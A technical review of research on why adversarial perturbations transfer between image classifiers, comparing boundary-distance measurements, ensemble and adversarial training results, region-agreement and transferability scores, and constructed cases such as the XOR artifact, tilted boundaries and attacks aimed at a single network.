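With a budget of 5, the attack would still transfer if the gap were ten times the measured 0.32, so a high transfer rate at this budget is weak evidence that the boundaries are close. The measured gaps are better evidence, because they imply that for a typical input, a budget about 20% above the minimum would be enough to transfer to an undefended target, and about 40% above would be enough for the defended one. Transfer rates at such small budgets would test this prediction directly, but Tramèr and colleagues do not report any.

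A budget of 5 is also large compared with the distances between digits. Logistic regression changes its answer about 4 units along the path from a digit to the nearest image of another class. An attacker with a budget of 5 could start turning some digits into others, and both models would then be right to change their answers. The fast gradient method isn't designed to make such changes, but at this budget a successful attack on two models may not reveal a shared flaw.

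### Training on other models' attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* examined why networks trained against single-step attacks remain vulnerable to transferred ones. In ordinary adversarial training, the network trains on attacks computed from its own weights, so it can reduce its training loss either by resisting the attacks or by bending its loss surface near the data so that the gradient produces weak attacks. On a normally trained Inception v3, the single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a stronger iterative attack did. After adversarial training, this fell to 7%.

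The proposed remedy is to generate some of the training attacks on other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken these attacks, so the network has to learn to resist them. This pushes its decision boundary away from the data along other models' adversarial directions, which are the ones that matter for transfer. The method replaces half of the images in each training batch with adversarial versions, rotating their source between the network being trained and the fixed ones.

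The table gives error rates in percent. The attacks change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and at most 16 of 256 brightness levels on ImageNet. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of 12 transferred attacks on MNIST and 20 on ImageNet.

| Network and training | Clean images | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (MNIST), adversarial training | 1.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
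| Same, with attacks from one fixed network | 1.3 | 1.9 | 17.2 |
| Same, with attacks from three fixed networks | 1.4 | 3.6 | 14.5 |
| Fully connected (MNIST), adversarial training | 2.6 | 25.5 | 32.5 |
| Same, with attacks from one fixed network | 2.6 | 21.5 | 38.6 |
| Same, with attacks from three fixed networks | 2.6 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet), ordinary training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
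| Same, adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Same, with attacks from two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ImageNet), adversarial training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Same, with attacks from two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The adversarially trained networks in the table were more vulnerable to the worst transferred attack than to a single-step attack on themselves, which is the usual sign of a misleading gradient. Training on attacks from fixed networks narrowed this difference on ImageNet. But for the fully connected MNIST network, training with one fixed source raised the error rate on the worst transferred attack from 32.5% to 38.6%, and only training with three fixed sources did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training.

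The fully connected network in the table has the same architecture as the network in the boundary measurements, which allows a rough check on the conclusion that transfer survives adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* transferred the fast gradient sign attack from an ordinary copy of this architecture to the adversarially trained one and found an error rate of only 21.8%. The attack usually failed even though it was larger than the budget of 5, since a change of 0.3 per pixel has an l2 length of about 6 on typical MNIST images after clipping. The comparison is imperfect because the defended network had trained on sign attacks of exactly this size, but it gives reason to doubt that small average gaps between boundaries guarantee transfer to every defended network.

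Ensemble adversarial training also proved less robust against later attacks. A note added to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* in April 2020 reports that an attack by Wu and colleagues cut the accuracy of the paper's most robust ImageNet model to 22%. The defence had moved the decision boundary farther away mostly along the directions that attacks used in 2017, and better attacks used other directions. The same note describes adversarial training with multi-step attacks as the state of the art against both white-box and black-box attacks.

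### How far adversarial training moves the boundary today

Recent adversarially trained networks have boundaries much further from the data than ordinary ones. We can estimate the difference by taking the CIFAR-10 accuracies from Paiton and colleagues, described in the previous section, and interpolating between the perturbation lengths they tested. The estimated median distance to the boundary along the first direction is about 0.11 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, roughly seven times as far.

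Their MNIST networks are closer to the 2017 experiment. A perturbation of length 2 along the first direction fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image, but the adversarially trained network kept 68.99% accuracy. At length 4, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.59%, so its boundary was farther out than the ordinary network's but still within a perturbation budget of 5 for almost every image.

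These distances are measured in the direction where each network's own boundary is closest, which an attacker working from another model does not know. A perturbation computed on an undefended source generally has to be longer to cross the target's boundary, because it points in a different direction. A transferred perturbation of length 2 should therefore fail on most images against this defended MNIST network. In the 2017 averages, by contrast, the defended boundary is only 2.27 away along the source's direction.

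*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the boundary during training and found that with standard training it kept moving closer to the images, even late in training when error rates were low. With adversarial training, the average distance from the images to the boundary stayed relatively high. The distance between the boundaries of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one can therefore depend on when training stopped.

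Adversarial training can leave the decision boundary closer to the images than the training budget. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure the average distance from images to the boundary for several adversarially trained ResNets. For the network trained against l-infinity attacks, this average was smaller than the training budget. If the training had fully succeeded, every image would be at least the budget away from the boundary. Because DeepFool can only overestimate the shortest distance, the true average may be even smaller.

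## Agreement between decision regions of modern networks

Tramèr and colleagues found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together on MNIST and DREBIN, whose inputs have 784 and 1,000 dimensions. ImageNet classifiers take inputs with about 150,000 dimensions and choose among 1,000 classes. At that scale, the gradients of normally trained networks are almost perpendicular to each other, and small adversarial perturbations rarely transfer between these networks. Adversarially trained classifiers are vulnerable to more of the same perturbations, even when their architectures differ.

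### Perpendicular gradients and matching boundaries

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The paper measured perturbation size as the root mean square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

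With perturbations of about 23 levels, the optimisation attack fooled the source network on every image and the other networks on 61% to 95% of images. Gaussian noise of about the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%. With perturbations of 1.2 to 1.6 levels, the attack still fooled the source network on every image, but fooled the others on at most 16%.

They also computed the cosine between the loss gradients of each pair of networks. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, or angles of about 88 to 89 degrees. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to models learning similar weights. A survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, suggests that this similarity may exist only on datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10.

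Two networks' gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still be related. Two random directions in 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative, so their average cosine over many images would be close to zero. The measured averages are all positive and 4 to 15 times as large as 0.0026. A step along one network's gradient therefore moves an image several times further along another network's gradient than a random step of the same length typically does.

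If the target's boundary is flat, a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 means that a transferred attack must be 25 to 100 times as long as the shortest distance to that boundary. Such an attack could still fit within 23 levels if the shortest distances are well under one level, as they may be for ordinary ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues did not measure these distances, and a boundary is unlikely to stay flat over such a long step.

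To see the boundaries, they took one photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the label each network gave across a plane through it. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. Each of the five networks gave the correct label only in a limited area around the photograph, and the edges of these areas nearly coincided. All five areas were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, even on the side opposite the gradient, where the correct label at first becomes more likely. The boundaries must therefore curve around the image or lie on both sides of it, because a single flat boundary can't produce this shape.

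The plot covers a single image, and its main axis comes from one network, so it gives little evidence about whether the networks agree along the other networks' gradients. It also shows a small hole in VGG-16's correct region that the other networks' regions lack. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes explain why very small adversarial perturbations exist but transfer poorly.

For another image, ResNet-152 gave wrong answers in four separate intervals along VGG-16's gradient, with correct answers in between. The line search that Tramèr and colleagues used on MNIST would record only the first change from correct to wrong. On such an image, two models could have a small inter-boundary distance even though a slightly longer step would restore the target's correct answer.

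### Why chosen labels rarely transferred

A targeted attack tries to make a model give a chosen wrong label. Liu and colleagues' optimisation attack produced that label on the source network for every image, but on the other networks for only 0% to 4% of images. Allowing perturbations of about 31 levels did not improve transfer.

Fast gradient attacks rarely produced the chosen label, even on the source network. A possible explanation is that each network used only 9 to 21 of its 1,000 labels in its plotted plane, so an attack that searches along a single line has little chance of reaching a label chosen in advance. This explanation doesn't apply to the optimisation attack, which can search in every direction and did reach the chosen label on the source network.

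Networks that misclassify the same adversarial image often give it different wrong labels, even when the attacker doesn't target a label. Liu and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on VGG-16 and found that when two networks both misclassified an image, their wrong labels matched 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. Goodfellow and colleagues found higher agreement, but their tests had only ten classes.

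A match rate of 13% is still high with 999 possible wrong labels. Some of the matches could come from shared default labels, since "jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of each network's wrong labels. But if two networks chose their wrong labels independently, with the frequencies that Liu and colleagues list, they would agree less than 5% of the time.

Targeted attacks transferred much better when Liu and colleagues computed them on four networks at once. The fifth network, which the attack had not used, gave the chosen label on 11% to 46% of images. They also plotted the networks' predictions on a plane of images through one such attack, and the areas where the four networks gave the chosen label overlapped closely. The fifth network, ResNet-101, had a much smaller area with nearly the same centre. The networks therefore share some regions for a given wrong label, but an attacker who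 sees only one network usually misses them.

### Scoring agreement over a plane

Plots like these depend on a person to judge the match. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, replaced that judgement with a score. They pick three random training images from CIFAR-10, take the plane that passes through all three, and ask two networks to label 2,500 points on it. If $S$ is the set of points, the score for that plane is

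$$R = \frac{\text{number of points in } S \text{ with the same label from both networks}}{|S|},$$

and the final score is the average over 500 planes. Somepalli and colleagues compare it to "intersection over union", but it is simply the share of points on which the networks agree. An agreement of 80% would correspond to an intersection over union of 67%.

They use planes through real images because networks' predictions vary little elsewhere. One DenseNet classified every image of random noise as "bird", and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified them all as "frog" or "automobile". They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly with its input gives nearly the same output over most of the pixel space. Agreement between networks on a plane through noise images would therefore reveal little about how they separate photographs.

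The table gives the agreement between separately trained copies of the same architecture, with stochastic gradient descent as the training algorithm.

| Architecture | Agreement between copies | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| ViT | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Different convolutional networks had similar decision regions, whether or not they contained skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers. The fully connected network, the ViT and the MLP-Mixer, which replaces convolution and attention with matrix multiplications, differed from the convolutional networks and from each other. Separately trained copies of a convolutional network agreed more when the network was wider. They agreed less when the network was only just large enough to fit its training data, particularly if 20% of the training labels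 were wrong, and its regions then broke into many small fragments. Training a student network to imitate a teacher's outputs usually made its regions more similar to the teacher's.

Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison between architectures. ResNet-18 classified 95.3% of test images correctly and the ViT 75.5%, so they can give the same label on at most 80.2% of those images. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the two make similar predictions on test data but have dramatically different boundaries. Based on their accuracy figures, however, the predictions also differ a good deal, and some of the disagreement between regions may arise because this small ViT is a worse classifier.

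The score also compares networks at a much coarser scale than that of adversarial perturbations. If the 2,500 points form a 50-by-50 grid and two of the images lie 15 units apart in the l2 norm, neighbouring points are about 0.37 apart, while perturbations of size 0.25 fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly every image. Two networks could therefore agree at almost every grid point and still have quite different adversarial directions, which generally don't lie in the plane.

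### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use transfer to measure how similar two networks are. They attack each network, test the resulting images on the other, average the two error rates over images that both networks originally classified correctly, and take the logarithm. Averaging makes the score symmetric but hides any difference between the two directions of transfer. For example, a pair with error rates of 60% one way and 0% the other gets the same score as a pair with 30% both ways.

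Hwang and colleagues argue that their score is steadier than earlier measures. They found that the region-agreement score varied a lot even with many samples, and they describe the search for distances to the boundary as unstable and computationally demanding. They also object that Tramèr and colleagues measure each model's distance without considering the other model, but they overlook the inter-boundary distance, which compares the two models directly.

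Their own score approximates the distance between boundaries only if the attack stops just past the source model's boundary. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of iterated attack that Charles and colleagues ran on MNIST. With a budget of 8/255 per colour value, PGD can go far beyond the source's boundary, so a high score doesn't require the two boundaries to be close.

They applied the score to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. This narrow range largely removes the accuracy problem that affects the region scores. They left out models with unusual training, such as extra training data. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from 13 architectural features. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation, activation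 function or attention.

ResNet-50 clusters with other classic convolutional networks, while ConvNeXt-T, also a convolutional network, falls in a cluster made up mostly of transformers, including Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T both begin by cutting the image into 4-by-4 patches.

Liu and colleagues reported that examples made on one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than examples made on VGG-16. But they compared only 100 images, and the differences were often only a few images. Hwang and colleagues tested 69 networks on 5,000 images, so their evidence that architecture affects transfer between ordinary networks is much stronger. Their score measures how well attacks transfer, so it can't explain why they transfer.

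### Sensitivity maps of robust classifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks: four ordinary ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) and an adversarially trained version of each. For every image and network, they reduced the loss gradient to a sensitivity map, which gives each colour value +1 if its gradient is above 0.00001, −1 if it is below −0.00001, and 0 otherwise.

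The similarity of two maps is their cosine. If $s$ positions have the same nonzero sign in both maps, $d$ have opposite signs, and the maps have $n_1$ and $n_2$ nonzero entries, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s - d}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}} .$$

Suppose each map has 10,000 nonzero entries, and 6,000 of them are at the same positions in both maps. If the signs match at 4,500 of those positions, the similarity is 0.3. If they match at only 3,000, the similarity is zero, even though both networks are sensitive to the same part of the image. When no entry is zero, the similarity equals $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of positions with matching signs. For linear models whose weights all have the same size, this quantity also determines whether a sign attack transfers.

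The average similarity over 100 images was near zero between ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones, but consistently positive between robust classifiers of different architectures. The robust classifiers' maps also concentrated on the objects in the images, while the ordinary classifiers' maps looked noisy.

Wang and colleagues then tested transfer using untargeted PGD with a budget of 4/255 on 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. Attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers on an average of 2.8% of images. The table gives the error rates for attacks transferred between robust classifiers, with each network's error rate under a direct attack in brackets.

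| Source (robust) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (32.2%) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | (14.2%) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | (42.0%) | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | (32.4%) |

Attacks transferred between robust classifiers caused errors on only 5.8% of images on average. But these targets also resist direct attacks, so Wang and colleagues divide each transferred error rate by the target's error rate under direct attack. The ratios range from 10% to 32% and average 18%.

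The errors seem to depend on the perturbation, not only on how easily these images can be pushed over a boundary. The attack from the ordinary ResNet-50 on its robust counterpart caused errors on only 0.4% of images, or 1.2% after the same division, although the two share an architecture. The attack in the other direction fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%, the same asymmetry that Goodfellow and colleagues saw on MNIST.

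Part of the agreement may come from shared training recipes. The robust ViT-B and Swin-B come from the same 2022 study, and the highest rate in the table between two different networks is from Swin-B to ViT-B. A fairer test would use several robust classifiers for each architecture, taken from unrelated studies.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and varied the image encoder, using either the ordinary CLIP encoder or one of three robust encoders with the same architecture. Attacks computed with the ordinary encoder caused errors on at most 0.6% of questions when the system used a robust one. Attacks transferred between robust encoders caused errors on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. Every system used the same language model, so that alone cannot explain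 why attacks transferred between robust encoders.

They warn that breaking one robust defence may make the whole family of defences vulnerable. For the image classifiers, the evidence supports a weaker claim, because on average more than 90% of transferred attacks still failed.

### Damage to the image or a shared direction

Many studies of transfer use untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues warn that perturbations this large may destroy enough of the image to confuse any network. A high transfer rate would then not be evidence that the networks share an adversarial direction.

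They support this by changing only the source model. With a budget of 16/255, PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers on 6.2% of images on average, while PGD on the robust Swin-B fooled the four ordinary classifiers on 78.5%. The best of six attacks designed to transfer well reached 71.9% from the ordinary ResNet-50 at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255.

The fall at the smaller budget doesn't prove that the larger one damages the image. Even if two networks shared a direction, a quarter of the budget would move the image only a quarter as far towards the target's boundary, so many attacks would fall short. The low rate of 6.2% also indicates that a change of 16 levels alone doesn't ruin a photograph, so any damage would have to come from the form of the perturbations computed on robust networks, which concentrate on the object. Checking whether people can still recognise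 the images would help to separate the two explanations.

Targeted attacks are a better test because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular label out of 1,000. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the best attack computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on the other networks for 11.7% of images. Five of the seven attacks, including PGD, did so for less than 1%.

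### Why the results differ from MNIST

On MNIST, the flat-boundary estimate put the angle between two undefended models at about 33 degrees, while the gradients of the ImageNet networks are 88 to 89 degrees apart. Some of this difference could come from the data. A digit classifier can rely on relatively few pixels, mostly around the strokes, but photographs have many more dimensions in which two networks can differ without losing accuracy.

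The budgets also differ. An l2 budget of 5 on MNIST allows a root mean square change of 46 levels per pixel, more than ten times what a budget of 4/255 allows. The table compares transfer between ordinary networks, with all budgets in the same units.

| Experiment | Size of change, out of 255 levels | Transfer to other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, fully connected pair, MNIST | up to 46 | 94% |
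| Tramèr and colleagues, convolutional pair, MNIST | up to 46 | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues, large changes, ImageNet | about 23 | 61% to 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, PGD, ImageNet | up to 16 | 3.0% to 8.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, PGD, ImageNet | up to 4 | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, small changes, ImageNet | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |

The size of the changes alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. Liu and colleagues' smallest changes transferred to some networks more often than changes of up to 16 levels did in 2026. The studies used different attacks, but also different networks. The 2016 study compared convolutional networks developed within a few years of each other, while Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the result on a ConvNeXt and two transformers. Hwang and colleagues' measure puts these three in different groups from the classic ResNets.

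Adversarial training has also changed since 2017, when Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it barely moved the boundary. The robust ResNet-50 in the 2026 study withstood 67.8% of direct attacks and nearly every attack transferred from its ordinarily trained counterpart. This fits the finding of Paiton and colleagues that training affects the shape of the boundary more than architecture does. It is also consistent with the architectural clusters that Hwang and colleagues found, because they mostly compared networks with ordinary training, so architecture was the main difference between them.

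## Accurate models whose adversarial examples do not transfer

Small perturbations computed on one ordinary ImageNet network rarely fool another. These networks differ in architecture, training recipe and starting weights, so it is hard to tell which difference prevents transfer. In a constructed example, the cause is known. Most of the constructions below involve accurate models that are each easy to fool. Attacks on one do not fool the other, but some perturbation of modest size fools both.

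### Digits with an XOR artifact

Tramèr and colleagues began with a linear and a quadratic model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and fast gradient attacks with an l2 budget of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues then altered the data by letting pixels take negative values and giving two pixels at the centre of every image a pattern. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product is negative in every 3 and positive in every 7. They call the pattern an XOR artifact, after "exclusive or", the logical operation that checks whether two inputs differ.

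A linear model can't use this pattern. Suppose the pixels take the values $v$ and $-v$. For any weights, the model's scores for the two patterns that mark a 7 have the same sum as its scores for the two that mark a 3, because the weights cancel in both sums. So the model can't use these two pixels alone to give both patterns of one class a positive score and both patterns of the other a negative score. A quadratic model has a weight for every product of two pixels, so it can separate the classes using only the product of these two.

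Both models were still easy to fool after training on the altered images. The fast gradient method fooled the linear model as before. Tramèr and colleagues report that flipping the sign of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic model. Taken literally, this can't work, because flipping both pixels leaves their product unchanged, since $(-a)(-b) = ab$. The attacker has to flip only one. Neither attack transferred to the other model, and fooling both required adding the two perturbations.

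Tramèr and colleagues give no transfer rates, accuracies or perturbation sizes for the altered images, so a reader can't check how close to zero the transfer rate fell from its earlier level above 60%.

They also mention a simpler way to break transfer, which is to train two models on separate sets of input features. They expect attacks on a third model, trained on all the features, to fool both. Whether this happens depends on how the third model weights the features. Suppose an input has two features, both equal to 1, and each of the first two models classifies by the sign of a different feature. If the third model adds the features with equal weights, its nearest boundary point is (0, 0), where the other two models' boundaries meet, so a slightly longer attack fools all three. If its weights are (3, 1), an attack of size 1.27 fools it and the first model, but an attack in the same direction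 must have a size of about 3.2 to fool the second. The XOR artifact is a more demanding test because both models receive every pixel.

### A version with three features

A smaller example keeps the structure of the altered digits and lets us compute every quantity. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and give each input three features:

- $z$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.4;
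- $a$ is +1 or −1 at random;
- $b$ equals $y\cdot a$, so that $a\cdot b = y$.

The feature $z$ stands for the digit and the pair $(a, b)$ for the two centre pixels. The best linear model predicts the sign of $z$. It is wrong only when $z$ falls more than 2.5 standard deviations from its mean toward the other class, so it is about 99.4% accurate. Neither $a$ nor $b$ alone carries any information about the label, and giving them weight would only add noise to the score.

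The quadratic model of Tramèr and colleagues, $x^\top A x$ plus a constant, has no linear terms, so $z$ can enter only through $z^2$, $za$ and $zb$. The term $ab$ equals the label, so a quadratic model that uses only this term is always right.

The table gives the smallest l2 attacks on a typical positive input, with $z = a = b = 1$. Each attack must be very slightly larger than the stated size to succeed.

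| Attack | Change to the input | Size | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the linear model | $z$ moves from 1 to just below 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| On the quadratic model | $a$ moves from 1 to just below 0 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| On both | $z$ and $a$ both move to just below 0 | 1.41 | Wrong | Wrong |

The smallest perturbation that fools the linear model varies in length with $z$ and averages about 1. Making the attacks larger doesn't make them transfer. Pushing $z$ to −10 leaves $ab$ at 1, and pushing $a$ to −10 leaves $z$ at 1. But both models can be fooled at once by a perturbation only 41% longer than the smallest one needed for either model. The increase is the same for two linear models with perpendicular normals. Attacks can therefore fail to transfer at every size even though a shared adversarial perturbation exists.

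The fast gradient method misses the small perturbation that fools the quadratic model. At this input, the gradient of $ab$ pushes $a$ and $b$ towards zero at the same rate. After a step of length $t$ the product is $(1 - t/\sqrt2)^2$, which falls to zero at $t = 1.41$ and then rises again, so the model never gives a wrong answer. The attacker has to pick one of the two pixels to change, as flipping a single sign does. Testing the model with the gradient step alone would wrongly suggest that it resists attacks.

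The example assumes that the quadratic model ignores $z$. Suppose that its score were $ab + cz$ instead, for some positive weight $c$. An attack of size $t$ on the linear model would then lower this score from $1 + c$ to $1 + c(1 - t)$, and it would transfer once

$$t > 1 + \frac{1}{c}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, an attack of size 3 is enough to transfer. At a budget of 4, transfer fails only if $c$ is at most 1/3. The quadratic model could also have used the ink of the altered digits, since most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and squaring them changes little. Transfer therefore failed there only because training gave the artifact most of the weight.

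The example also needs two types of model that use different features of the data. Two quadratic models would both rely on $ab$, so moving $a$ past zero would fool both. Shifting an input along the difference between class means doesn't help an attacker here, because the class means differ only in $z$ and the shift leaves $ab$ unchanged.

### Tilted boundaries

Two linear models that see the same features can also fail to share attacks. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe how. Suppose that the data spread widely along a direction $u$, which separates the classes, and hardly vary along a perpendicular direction $v$. A linear classifier with the unit normal

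$$n = \cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v$$

has a boundary tilted by the angle θ. Because the inputs all have nearly the same value along $v$, tilting the boundary changes few of their labels.

Tanay and Griffin calculate how few when the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary. If $r$ is the standard deviation along $v$ divided by that along $u$, then tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the answer on a share of inputs equal to

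$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(r\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(r\tan\theta_1)\Big].$$

In their example the variance along $v$ is a millionth of the variance along $u$, so $r$ is 0.001. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. The formula overestimates the share of changed answers for well-separated classes, because a normal distribution centred on the boundary puts many inputs close to it.

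Tilting the boundary changes the shortest attack far more than it changes the model's answers. An input at distance 1 from the untilted boundary, with no displacement along $v$, is only cos 81°, or 0.16, from a boundary tilted by 81 degrees. The shortest attack moves it 0.154 along $v$ and only 0.024 along $u$. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 along $u$, the input ends up about 150 standard deviations from the rest of the data along $v$, though it has hardly moved towards the other class.

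Tilting only one model blocks transfer only from the tilted model to the untilted one. An attack on the untilted model moves the input along $u$ and reaches both boundaries after one unit, so it transfers. An attack on the tilted model crosses the untilted boundary only at a length of 6.4, about 41 times the length that fools the tilted model. To block transfer both ways, the two models must tilt in different directions. The table gives the l2 sizes for the same input, with every tilt at 81 degrees.

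| Source and target | Size that fools the source | Size at which the same attack also fools the target | Cheapest perturbation that fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untilted source, tilted target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted source, untilted target | 0.16 | 6.4 | 1 |
| Both tilted, along perpendicular directions | 0.16 | 6.4 | 0.22 |
| Both tilted, in opposite directions | 0.16 | Never | 1 |

In the third row, each model agrees with the untilted model on 99.8% of inputs, and the two agree with each other on at least 99.6%. A perturbation of length 0.22 can fool both, but an attack computed on either one must be 29 times as long to fool both. In the last row, an attack on one model moves the input away from the other's boundary, and the smallest perturbation that fools both points along $u$.

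These models are consistent with the bound on the angle between linear separators with large margins. A tilt of 81 degrees reduces the margin to about 16% of its untilted size, far below the 71% at which the bound begins to guarantee that an attack on one model moves an input towards the other's boundary. All accurate linear classifiers remain vulnerable along the class-mean direction after tilting, but tilting adds much shorter attacks that the models don't share.

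The mechanism assumes that the data have directions of low variance and that training tilts the boundary along them. Tanay and Griffin checked the second assumption by training linear support vector machines on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that keeps the weights small. The angle between a model's weights and the difference between the class means was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate levels and rose again at the weakest settings, where the models fitted the training set almost perfectly.

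Rescaling the pixels before training produced large tilts without this loss of accuracy. A support vector machine trained on individually normalised pixels had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86 degrees. Another, trained after PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance along its principal components, had a test error of 1.5% and a tilt of about 90 degrees. An attack of about $10^{-18}$ fooled the second model. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that random noise would fool it just as easily, so it is an extreme case in which the rescaling amplified numerical error.

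They did not test whether attacks transfer between their models. A linear support vector machine has one best weight vector for given data and settings, so two identical runs would produce boundaries with the same tilt and share every attack. Transfer should fail only between models that differ in their data, preprocessing or regularisation. It is likely to fail between the two rescaled models, because one puts most of its weight on a few pixels around the edge of the image and the other on pixels in the top right corner.

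### Fitting noise in the labels or the images

Tanay and Griffin also built a dataset on which a linear model tilts when it fits noise. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A support vector machine tilted by only 3 degrees when it was allowed to misclassify some training images. When it had to classify all of them correctly, it tilted by 87 degrees, because it had to find a direction that happened to separate the corrupted images.

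In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) generated all-black and all-white images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus noise of up to 0.1, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images to fit 99.9% of their labels, adversarial changes of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the training set, and the vulnerability appeared only when the data had both pixel noise and wrong labels. Nakkiran's explanation is that fitting the wrong labels forces the network to change its output sharply over short distances.

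Neither experiment measured transfer, but we can infer that short attacks on one model should mostly fail on another if the two overfit separate training samples. The corrupted images and wrong labels in one sample are unrelated to those in the other, so the models would bend or tilt their boundaries in unrelated directions. Two models that overfit the same sample could still share some of these distortions.

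### Attacks aimed at a single network

Nakkiran's main construction uses ordinary networks and changes the attack. Let $f$ be the network under attack, $y$ the correct label of the image $x$, and $t$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The usual PGD attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises the loss $L(f, x', t)$. Nakkiran adds a second term:

$$L(f, x', t) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_i, x', y),$$

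where $f_1,\dots,f_N$ are other networks trained for the same task. Minimising the sum pushes $f$ towards the wrong label and keeps the others on the correct one.

He used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten of them in the second term. Each attack took ten steps, with a budget of 8/255 per colour value in the l-infinity norm or 2.5 in the l2 norm. He then tested the perturbed images on a ResNet-18 that the attack had not used, and counted a transfer when that network gave the chosen wrong label.

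| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nearly every image therefore has an adversarial example that fools one network but very rarely makes a newly trained network with the same architecture predict the attacker's chosen label. The transfer figures don't count the new network's other mistakes, but a second experiment suggests it would usually predict the original class.

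Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had devised the experiment to test whether a new network can learn from patterns in adversarial perturbations. It labels each perturbed training image with the wrong class that the attack targeted, then trains a new network on the result. With l-infinity PGD perturbations, the new network was 23.7% accurate on clean test images, well above the 10% expected by chance, although its training images all looked mislabelled to a person. With Nakkiran's perturbations, it was only 2.5% accurate. It gave 75.9% of clean test images the label one place further along the list, the same shift as in its training labels. It had learned from the visible content of the images and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

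Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result strengthens the link they had proposed between transfer and patterns that many models use to predict the class. A perturbation without such patterns does not transfer, and a new network learns nothing about the class from it.

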